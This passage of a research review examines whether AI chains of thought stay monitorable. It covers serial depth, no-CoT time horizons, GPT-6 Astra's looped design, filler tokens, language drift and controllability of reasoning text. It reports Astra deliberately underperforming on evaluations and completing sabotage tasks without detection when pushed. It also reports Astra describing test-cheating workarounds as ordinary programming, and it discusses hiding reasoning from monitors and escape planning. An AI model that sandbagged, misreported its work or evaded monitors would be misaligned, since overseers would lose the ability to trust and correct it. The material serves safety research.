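Even comparisons of these bounds need care. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also built a tool that calculates bounds automatically, and its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than their own. From a trial with the tool, they suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. But the mixture-of-experts model in the trial had 28 layers, while the ordinary one had 48. In the tool's later figures for Gemma 4, the mixture-of-experts model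 has the higher bound, at 21,235 compared with 13,750 for a larger ordinary model.

### How depth grows in other designs

The designs differ by much more than these uncertainties. In this table, based on Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis, L is the number of layers, D the width of the model, T the number of tokens and K the number of hidden thoughts. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
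|---|---|
| Transformer with readable tokens | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous thought, with unreadable vectors | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Persistent memory that stores vectors | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

In a transformer, each new token starts a new path of computation, so a long text adds almost nothing to the depth of silent reasoning, but in a recurrent network one path can run through the hidden state from the first token to the last. A model like Coconut that took a thousand steps in continuous thought would have a thousand times the depth of one forward pass.

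Some recurrent designs are shallower than they look. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba, a well-known alternative to the transformer, normally updates its hidden state one token at a time but could compute the same result in parallel. Its updates combine in much the same way as the swaps, so its depth is only moderately greater than a transformer's.

### Which steps count as readable

All these figures depend on which points people count as readable, and that choice can matter a lot for a model like DiffusionGemma, which Google released in 2026. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the words it is considering there.

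Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated its depth both ways. If nobody can read the intermediate steps, the upper bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model on which DiffusionGemma is based. If people can read them, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The first figure assumes all 48 revisions, and the model usually stops after 12 to 16.)

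Engels and colleagues tested which figure is closer to the truth by removing from each vector every word the model gave a probability below 3%. Scores on mathematics, science and programming tests did not fall. More than 85% of the remaining words matched or resembled the final word at that position or a nearby one. This is fairly good evidence that people can read most of what passes from one revision to the next.

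The finished text can still leave out some of the reasoning. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, writing "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms and then replaced it. A reader who saw only the finished text would miss a digit that the answer depended on. Engels and colleagues also say that their case for counting the steps as readable is not conclusive, and that more training for correct answers could make the vectors harder to read.

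Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule that settles such cases before training starts. They count a step as readable only if it is "natural-language-rooted", which requires three things:

- The model first learned to produce that output by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Developers have not added outputs that had no meaning in that material, such as vectors or invented tokens.
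- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

Sheffield and colleagues call the longest path between such steps the NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. Coconut and DiffusionGemma both have a high depth, regardless of how much researchers can read from their vectors. A diffusion model that passed on only ordinary tokens would have a low one. So would a standard model whose written reasoning had turned into gibberish during training, because the measure depends on where the tokens came from, not on whether they are still readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for a measure that developers can calculate in advance. A low NLS depth is therefore no evidence for premise 3, that needed words keep their ordinary meaning.

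They also count gates differently, treating any function of two 32-bit values as one gate and allowing at most 10²⁶ gates in total. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490. Depth figures are therefore comparable only if people calculate them the same way. This matters now that OpenAI has cited depth to answer concerns about its Astra model.

For a standard transformer, their estimate is

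NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where d is the width of the model and S is the length of the text. No open model that reasons in writing has an NLS depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that, if past trends continue, the depth of standard designs will double only every three to four years. Running the whole stack of layers twice would double it at once.

NLS depth is known to have a flaw, which is that it can overstate how much hidden reasoning a model could do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, has an unusually high NLS depth because each of its 61 layers twice runs a long routine for rescaling numbers. These routines add up to 12,200 units of depth, but each works on only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so they can hardly contain hidden reasoning.

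### Depth and the task at hand

Proving that a model must write to do a task requires showing that the task takes more depth than the model has between tokens. Opaque serial depth gives an upper bound on what the model can do silently, though the model may use only a small part of that depth for anything like reasoning. The proof also requires a minimum depth for the task, which nobody knows how to establish for realistic tasks. Even if the general problem is very deep, a model may have memorized the answer to a particular question. So a low upper bound gives some assurance about what a model can't do silently, but it can't show that a particular chain of thought was needed.

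A calculation's depth also doesn't depend on its subject matter. Squaring 5 a thousand times is deep but harmless. Slipping a well-known security flaw into a program could be shallow, since the model may only have to recall the flaw and recognise a place for it. Sheffield and colleagues, like Korbak and colleagues, expect many of the most serious threats to take a lot of planning, which would be deep. That seems likely if nobody has thought of the plan before, but it is less clear if the model has already read it.

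## How much current models can work out without writing

Researchers can't yet tell from theory which realistic tasks require a model to write out its reasoning, so they stop the model from writing anything before its answer and see which tasks it can still do.

### No-CoT time horizons

Scores on different tests can't be combined directly into an overall measure, because a chess puzzle and a chemistry question have no common scale of difficulty. Researchers therefore compare tasks by how long they take a person. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it solves half the time without written reasoning. A model with a three-minute horizon gets about half of three-minute tasks right when it has to answer at once.

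*Think Fast*, a project from 2026, measures how much models can work out without writing. It uses 37 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, on subjects including science exams, competition mathematics, chess, logic puzzles, programming and spotting sabotage by another AI. In 31 of them, the model's whole output is one token, so it has no room to write out its reasoning. In the other six, it must write a longer answer, such as a program, without writing out its reasoning first.

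The researchers start from an estimate of how long each question takes a person. They record which questions the model gets right, correct for lucky guesses, and fit a curve on which success falls as the tasks get longer. In effect the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human working time, P(t) is the share of such tasks that the model solves, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the share is one half.

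For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate of h was 3.0 minutes. This is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

Ariel and colleagues showed that just asking a model not to reason often doesn't work. When they later tested GPT-6 Astra, they set its reasoning effort to low and told it to answer from recall. They confirmed that it produced no hidden reasoning tokens in one batch of 71,000 answers.

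### The estimate for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *Think Fast* researchers tested it and published the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026). They believe its horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Taken at face value, the narrower range is 5 to 13 times the horizon of GPT-5.5.

The estimate is weak because the tests were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and a benchmark on which a model almost never fails shows only that its horizon is longer than those tasks. Fitting the curve to the real results alone gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest tasks tested. The value of b was only about 0.28, which makes the curve nearly flat. Halving the length of a task raises the expected success rate from 50% to just 55%, so a small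 error in the success rates causes a huge error in the estimated horizon.

The researchers therefore invented ten more benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This brought the horizon down to 18.7 minutes and gave the interval of 8 minutes to an hour. They argued that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles and would presumably fail longer versions, and that it would be surprising if it could do a 32-hour task without writing. When they varied the number and length of the invented tests, the middle estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. They also tried dropping the benchmarks on which Astra scored near the maximum. This gave 9.2 minutes, which they think is too low because it leaves out Astra's best results.

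A commenter on the post objected that the one-hour upper limit comes from assuming that Astra would fail every longer test. The commenter wouldn't have been surprised to see it solve 60% of real tasks that take two to four hours. The commenter argued that Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success doesn't fall smoothly as tasks get longer, and that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes. One of the researchers replied that the invented tests weren't "super principled" but gave more reasonable bounds than the alternative.

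The objection seems right. Even with the zeros included, the fitted curve gives Astra a success rate of about 26% on two-hour tasks and 10% on 16-hour ones, so it fits neither the real data nor the invented data very well. The 80% horizon, the length of task that Astra solves four times out of five, is more stable, at 1.0 minute without the invented tests and 1.5 minutes with them. Without writing, Astra is reliable only on quite short tasks, and it is unclear how long a task it can solve less reliably.

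Estimates for mathematics are more reliable because Astra still fails many of the problems. On the competition problems in *Think Fast*, its horizon is about 15 minutes by one way of fitting the curve and 24 by another, with no invented tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, first estimated Astra's horizon on mathematics at about 30 minutes. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story on AISI's December report, reports that Astra later solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before got past about 6. These times are estimates of difficulty, but both groups found that Astra can do much harder mathematics silently than earlier models could.

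The jump came sooner than forecast. Using data up to April 2026, *Think Fast* had predicted that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) drew on expert interviews to describe how people's ability to oversee AI was likely to erode, including the oversight that depends on models needing to write down their reasoning. AISI then tracked the properties that make models monitorable, and by December *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of them were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

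### An uneven skill

A single time horizon doesn't show the large differences between tasks. This table shows some of the two models' scores from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, when neither could write out its reasoning.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Tracking what characters believe | 59% | 99% |
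| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract patterns) | 28% | 92% |
| Graduate science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder patterns) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

Astra follows a chain of ten lookups without a mistake but fails 85% of KenKen puzzles, in which the solver fills a grid with digits so that no row or column repeats one and marked groups of squares reach given totals. The lookups are presumably easier because they come in a known order and a large model has enough layers for ten steps. A KenKen solver may have to try a digit, see what it rules out elsewhere and go back if it doesn't fit, and it is hard to predict how many rounds that will take.

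The researchers could fit a separate horizon for 16 of the benchmarks. These horizons range from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a test of spotting sabotage from an AI agent's actions alone, and half are below three minutes.

Given this spread, human working time can't be a good measure of how much step-by-step computation a model does. A person may need hours to read a long record of actions, but a transformer takes it in all at once, and the final judgement may take few steps. A model can also recall something that a person would have to derive. So a 20-minute horizon doesn't mean that Astra can silently do 20 minutes of human thinking step by step.

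The tests can also underestimate what a model can work out without writing it down. They measure what it can do when it has to answer immediately, but a model that is writing about something else has more token positions to compute over. Astra does better on some of these tests when the prompt includes filler tokens.

### The dispute over Astra's design

Two days before Astra's release, *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had built the model with recurrent depth, or looping. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim reported. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. But several of the experts in Kahn (2026), *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous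 step*, were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 could do little in one step, so later models had to start writing notes to themselves. Hashim therefore infers that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. Other OpenAI researchers said that the company had limited recurrence to keep the reasoning legible.

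Some critics thought any step in this direction broke a norm worth keeping. A 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to report changes that might make reasoning harder to monitor. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the position paper.

A factor of two in depth is more reassuring for some tasks than for others. Doubling the depth allows about twice as many steps of repeated squaring, but far more for tracking shuffled objects. If the trend in Merrill and Sabharwal's small trained models held, going from 24 layers to 48 would let a model follow a list of shuffles nearly thirty times as long. A general-purpose model would probably gain much less, though the gain might not be small.

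OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released Astra, acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

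OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its reasoning in innocent-looking text, and suggested that the risk of evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that take less reasoning. We would expect this from the argument from need, since a model can safely leave out only the reasoning it can do silently. These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

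The Stack quoted stronger language from the model's technical document, which described "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol at most output lengths, which suggests that Astra's writing less isn't the only cause. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said that monitoring chains of thought was a core part of the company's safety strategy and had no good substitute.

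### Capability or architecture

Whether looping caused the drop matters because a company can choose not to loop its models' layers but is unlikely to stop making the models more capable. The critics blamed the architecture, or at least feared where it would lead. Kahn reported that Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

Two months later, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) published evidence on both causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They studied four influences on a model: its initial training on large amounts of text, its architecture, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text generated by other models. For each influence, they looked at how well the model does without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains, as stand-ins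 for monitorability.

Better text prediction in the first stage of training improved silent reasoning, as did some changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase a model's control over its reasoning text. Pachocki and colleagues call the measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

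Their measure of prediction is perplexity. If a model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

and a lower number means better prediction. For the textbook's "all" and "the", with probabilities of 0.44 and 0.77, the perplexity is about 1.7, as if the model had been choosing between 1.7 equally likely tokens each time.

One likely reason that better prediction makes a model better at silent reasoning is that people often write down a result without the working. A model learning to predict the next token of such a text has one forward pass to produce the result, so it will predict better if it can work the result out silently. If this is right, developers train silent reasoning whenever they make a model better at predicting text, whether they want to or not.

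In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be more capable without a written chain of thought, and argues that looping can add to the effect. The link between perplexity and this ability is a correlation, though. Larger models usually have both lower perplexity and more layers, so comparing models doesn't easily separate the effect of better training from that of greater depth.

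Astra's scores don't settle the question either. *Think Fast* notes that Astra improved a lot on tasks that take several steps in a row, such as chains of lookups. It gained only 8 or 9 percentage points on school exams and almost nothing on encoding and decoding hidden messages. Extra depth would produce a pattern like this. But Astra also gained 25 points on graduate science questions, which depend heavily on knowledge, and only 6 on sudoku, where one might expect depth to help. A clean test would require training two models that differ only in the looping, which an outsider can't do with Astra.

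Both explanations are probably partly right. If so, avoiding recurrent depth would slow, but not stop, the loss of reasoning that models need to write down. Developers could also use a less capable model and let it write more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor. The developer pays for the extra writing, and the approach works only for tasks the smaller model can do at all.

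### The same text from two models

Suppose GPT-5.5 and Astra write identical solutions to the competition problems in *Think Fast*. Without writing, GPT-5.5 gets 39% of these problems right and Astra gets 77%, so on at least 38% of them Astra succeeds without written steps and GPT-5.5 fails. On those problems, GPT-5.5's solution is evidence of how it got the answer. Astra could have found the answer silently, in which case its solution is an account of that earlier reasoning, even though it appears before the answer.

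A time horizon also can't show whether a model needed to write out its reasoning for a particular answer. At the horizon, a model still solves half the tasks silently, far above the 1% limit in Bürger and colleagues' definition of a necessary chain of thought. On many tasks, the model sometimes needs to write and sometimes doesn't. To find out, a researcher has to ask the same model the same question many times with writing blocked.

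Most of the public figures are for OpenAI's models. draganover calls on every leading lab to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT horizons, as OpenAI has done. Until Anthropic and Google do the same for Claude and Gemini, anyone reading those models' reasoning has to guess how much of it the models needed to write down. Astra's figures are no substitute because they may partly reflect an unusual design.

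Commenters on the Astra estimate disagreed about how much dangerous reasoning a model could do within such a horizon. One argued that even four minutes is long enough to consider escaping and think of harmless-looking ways to explore it, and that a model can do this repeatedly during a long task. Another replied that 15 minutes to an hour is too short for real long-term planning or for getting past good monitors, if companies are competent. The second view is more convincing for standard transformers, which can connect separate periods of silent reasoning only through the text, than for looped designs that carry hidden results between tokens.

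Astra therefore probably still can't silently work out a plan that takes people weeks, so a monitor has good reason to read the text where such a plan would have to appear. For twenty-minute math problems, that reason was fairly strong with GPT-5.5 but is much weaker with Astra. Developers will have to repeat the measurement for each new model, and if the trend continues, each new model will need to write for fewer tasks.

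## Whether needed words mean what they say

A model that can't reach an answer without writing may still not need what the words mean. Take the weak model that writes "8 × 2 = 16" before it adds 7. It might need only the extra positions in the text, each of which gives the network another place to compute, in which case dots would work just as well. It might need the token "16", but as a private code for something else, as in the program that added 10 to every Catalan number. Or it might need "16" because the token means sixteen. A person can read the text as an explanation only in this last case, which is the normal one according to premise 3.

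Editing the text helps tell these cases apart. If the model does as well with dots in place of the words, it needed only the positions. If changing the 16 to an 18 makes the model answer 25, it was using the number as a person would read it. Wang adds that a fair test must change the meaning of the text while keeping the amount of computation fixed. Most comparisons between answers with and without a chain of thought change both.

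### Room to compute

Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on standard tests with a row of dots before the answer than without one. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that some transformers can benefit from the dots. It trained a four-layer model on lists of codes made of digits. The model had to determine whether any three codes added up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both make 10. With dots before the answer, the model reached 100% accuracy. On longer lists, models without dots did much worse, even after five times as many training steps.

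The dots help because the model can split the work across their positions. Four codes make six pairs. In one layer, the model can add up a different pair at each dot, and in the next it can check whether a third code brings that pair's total to zero. At the answer position, it then only has to check whether any dot had a match.

But dots don't allow a longer chain of steps. The model uses the result from its top layer to choose a written step, which then goes back in at the bottom layer. A dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it carries no result back. In the repeated squaring example, the model needs 625 before it can get 458, and 500 dots add no layers for the next squaring. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with any polynomial number of filler tokens still can't solve problems outside TC⁰.

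Pfau and colleagues found it hard to teach a model to use filler. It learned only from examples whose written steps divided the work in parallel, not from ordinary step-by-step examples. Large models have since learned to use filler without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition problems rose from 45% to 51% when filler tokens came before the answer. Telling the model that the filler numbers were distractors made no difference.

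GPT-6 Astra gains more from filler. *Think Fast* reports that it solved 77.1% of competition mathematics problems without any. Putting ten counting numbers before each problem raised that by 2.1 percentage points, 100 raised it by 9.5 and 500 by 12.4, while 1,000 did no better than 500. But ten numbers lowered Astra's score on a test of strategic scheming by about 14 points.

A 500-token chain of thought might therefore raise Astra's mathematics score by a similar amount even if its words were irrelevant. If accuracy falls when a researcher deletes a model's reasoning, some of the fall may come from losing the token positions rather than the words. The proper way to isolate the effect of the words is to compare the reasoning with filler of the same length.

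*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined what two large open models compute over filler. In one task, the models had to solve a short system of equations in which each value depends on the one before. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. It seems to have done so by making a chain that already fitted into the layers more reliable, which is consistent with the claim that filler can't lengthen a chain. Brauer and colleagues converted the hidden vectors at each layer and position into the tokens they made most likely. Over the filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order, from lower layers to higher ones, as when the model answered at once, but were spread over more positions.

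When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps instead, each value appeared in the hidden vectors just before the model wrote it. This is good evidence for premise 3, though only for simple algebra, because each number the model wrote was the one it had just computed.

The limit on filler holds for standard transformers. In looped designs that share stored vectors between turns, filler could lengthen the chain too. It is unclear whether Astra uses such a design.

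### Search records from the wrong maze

Dots don't mislead anyone, because they don't look like reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested a more troubling kind of text, which looks like reasoning but belongs to a different problem.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models, with about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a standard search algorithm exploring it cell by cell, and a correct path. The records follow strict rules, so a program could check any record a model wrote for errors such as trying to enter a wall. They then trained other models on the same mazes and paths, but paired each maze with the search record from a different maze.

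The table shows how often the models found a path and, when they did, how often their search record was valid. Each model trained on 500,000 examples. The unfamiliar mazes are open, cave-like layouts that neither training set contained.

| Training mazes | Search records | Paths found, familiar mazes | Valid records | Paths found, unfamiliar mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
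| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 95.4% |

The models with swapped records did at least as well as those with correct ones, and sometimes far better. Training by reward raised the score of the fourth model in the table from 56.2% to 89.1% on familiar mazes, while its share of valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. But nearly all records stayed valid in the model that had learned from correct records of loop-free mazes.

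In a smaller experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues varied the share of records they swapped. Accuracy fell when they swapped only some of the records, then recovered as the share approached 100%. *Position* (2025), a paper from the same group, suggests that models may benefit from a consistent pattern in the training data, whatever the pattern means.

These experiments show that text doesn't have to make sense to improve a model's answers. They are weaker evidence against premise 3. If a model solves one maze after writing a search record for another, the path presumably didn't come from the record, so the network must have found it silently, perhaps using the record as filler. Training on the records may also have taught the model something useful about grids. Either way, it didn't need the record's content, so premise 2 already fails for that content.

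The validity check also rejects a whole record for one bad line. Records can run to thousands of tokens, so an invalid record may still be mostly right.

The results may also not generalise to commercial models because the small models had never seen human language. Their tokens had no meaning beyond what the search records gave them, and swapping the records removed most of that. Developers don't normally train models on solutions to the wrong problems. However, Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, which had already been trained on ordinary text, though they warn that they don't know what it had seen before. Pretraining evidently doesn't stop a model from learning to write irrelevant text from irrelevant examples. Premise 3 depends on whether models drift away from ordinary meaning without such examples.

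### The natural-language prior

The main reason to expect the words to keep their ordinary meaning is that reward training starts with a model that has already learned from human text, which gives it what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a "natural language prior". Before the first reward, the model already writes "16" when it has computed sixteen and reads "16" as sixteen. To move to a private code, it would have to change how it writes and how it reads at the same time. If only one changed, it would get more answers wrong, and training would push it back.

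Dropping "the" or using a word a little loosely rarely spoils an answer, so the reward does little to prevent such small departures from ordinary usage. Gradual drift therefore seems plausible, even though a sudden switch to a code seems unlikely.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, try to make this precise. They define a model's drift as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

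where P gives the probabilities of the reasoning and answers people would write, π gives the model's, and KL is a standard measure of how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. They prove that training a model to imitate fixed examples puts an upper limit on drift, while rewarding only correct answers puts none. They also prove that any limit on drift limits how much reward a model can earn. They take this to suggest that developers of the most capable models can't make chains of thought easier to monitor without harming performance.

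That conclusion goes well beyond the proof, because the formula counts changes in the answers as well as in the reasoning. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time. A model that gets it right 99.9% of the time has a drift of at least 0.37 from its answers alone, and at 99.9999% the drift is at least 1.06, even if both models write the same plain English.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model gave right answers after the kind of reasoning that leads people to wrong ones, that reasoning would have to mean something different to the model. But a model could also write, in plain English, correct reasoning that few people would have thought of. The formula would count that as drift even though a monitor could read it.

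### Drift towards illegible text

Sullivan and Koller's experiments give some support to the worry. They trained three small models on school mathematics, by imitation and by reward, then cut off each model's reasoning at various points and asked other models to guess the answer that model would give. For Llama and Gemma, which could hardly do the problems beforehand, reward training produced reasoning that was harder to follow than imitation did. One Llama model, for instance, confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, there was almost no difference.

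This fits their hypothesis that drift comes with learning something new, though three models and one set of problems are thin evidence. Llama and Gemma also reached only 23% and 12% accuracy after reward training. For these two, models from separate reward-training runs were worse at following each other's reasoning than models from separate imitation runs, but the reverse was true for Qwen. If larger models behave like Llama and Gemma, a monitor trained the same way as the model it watches might still misread that model's reasoning.

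Reasoning from much larger models has included stranger text, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from OpenAI's o3. A participant in the forum discussion *The unintelligibility is ours* doubts that this is an efficient code, since such a code would be unlikely to repeat a word. The participant thinks o3 drifted into such phrases because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person. That seems plausible, but it doesn't show whether o3 needed the odd words.

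Some apparent drift comes from faulty software. *r1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of an experiment in which DeepSeek's R1 had often written gibberish. In the original data, a judge model rated about 20% of the reasoning as highly illegible, and 71% of the highly illegible attempts led to wrong answers. When the same model ran on a different company's servers, the judge rated none of its reasoning highly illegible, and the share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. The original researcher accepted that the setup had contaminated the results, but noted that illegible text could still help a model somewhat.

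Researchers don't agree on what "legible" means. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), some define it by whether a person can follow the text and others by whether a weaker model can use it to catch bad answers. A text can read smoothly but skip steps that only a strong model could fill in. Readers may also understand every step without knowing which ones mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step influenced the answer and found that this was hard to tell from the text, especially when the answer was correct.

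A penalty on length could speed up drift, since abbreviations and missing words save tokens. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who compressed text until people couldn't read it but models still could. A model under pressure to be brief could therefore write reasoning that it can use but people can't read. Some recent reasoning already leaves out words. One of GPT-5.5's chains of thought, printed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), begins "We need answer multiple choice." That is still easy to understand, and the example doesn't show whether a length penalty caused the omission.

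If developers add tokens that never appeared in human text, those tokens get all their meaning from later training, so a reader has no ordinary meaning to start from. This is why Sheffield and colleagues don't count such tokens as readable.

Developers can also change how a model words its reasoning without grading that reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen when developers reward only safe-looking outputs. The model may carry the habit of looking safe into its reasoning. Or, because later text depends on earlier text, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking output more likely, so the reward strengthens both. The words might keep their dictionary meanings, but the model would have learned to choose them partly because they look safe.

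### How freely a model can choose its words

If a model can't change how it writes while it reasons, we have some assurance that it isn't adjusting its words to suit a reader. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tests this ability on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. Controllability is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

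The leading models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning reduced it. In one open model, controllability fell to less than a tenth of its starting value during reward training. OpenAI took the low scores as good news for monitoring, but said it didn't know what caused them or whether they would last.

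They didn't stay that way. Because longer texts are harder to control, the system card compares texts of similar length. These are the results for 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Texts that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra's control increased during reward training, the opposite of what OpenAI had seen in the open model. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, and quite confident that changes to the architecture aren't specifically the cause. It also found that control rose along with the ability to work without writing.

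That link matters for premise 3, because a model can write anything when it doesn't need the text. OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models not to reason about the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and answered correctly, presumably because it just remembered the name. When Astra worked through a physics problem in alternating capital and small letters, the text was ugly but readable, and it contained the whole calculation.

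The 60.9% therefore mixes control over needed words with control over unneeded ones. One of the three question sets behind it contains graduate science questions, and Astra gets 89% of a selection of such questions right without writing anything. A better test of premise 3 would include only questions that Astra gets wrong when it can't write, and check whether it can solve them in writing while avoiding the obvious words.

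Some researchers also worry that a model could hide the reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, but OpenAI found no evidence of this in Astra. Ordinary wording can still mislead a reader. In coding tests that a model could pass only by cheating, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as normal modular programming.

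## Whether needed reasoning shows what influenced the answer

Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning and uses every word in its ordinary sense, the text may omit what a reader most wants to know. One reader might be checking whether the model cheated, and another whether it treated a patient differently because she was a woman. Premise 4, that the text contains the information the reader is looking for, can hold for one question and fail for the other, so researchers have to test it for each question.

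### Easy hints and hard hints

In many of these tests, researchers take a multiple-choice question, add a hint that points to a wrong option, and see whether the model picks that option more often. If it does, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In the earlier studies, models often followed hints without mentioning them, which made many researchers doubt chains of thought in general.

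Emmons and colleagues (2025) suspected that those hints were too easy, because a model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything down. They therefore added hints that took work to decode. According to Dhoot, who repeated the experiment in 2026, Emmons and colleagues found that Gemini models often followed easy hints without mentioning them. With hard hints, the models picked the hinted option about as often as with no hint. When they did use a hard hint, they decoded it in their written reasoning.

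Dhoot tested 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5. One of the hard hints gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder after dividing X + D by 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hint points to C.

With easy hints, every model silently followed the hint more often than it would have picked that option without the hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two of the open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With hard hints, it was never more than about 5 points.

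Each model answered only 60 questions, though, so 5 points is three questions, and the test could easily miss occasional silent use of hard hints. Dhoot also kept only questions that the model could get right at least half the time without a hint. A model that can answer the question has little need to decode a puzzle first, and if it ignores the hint, we don't learn whether it would have mentioned using it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model was unable to use the hint silently or just didn't need it.

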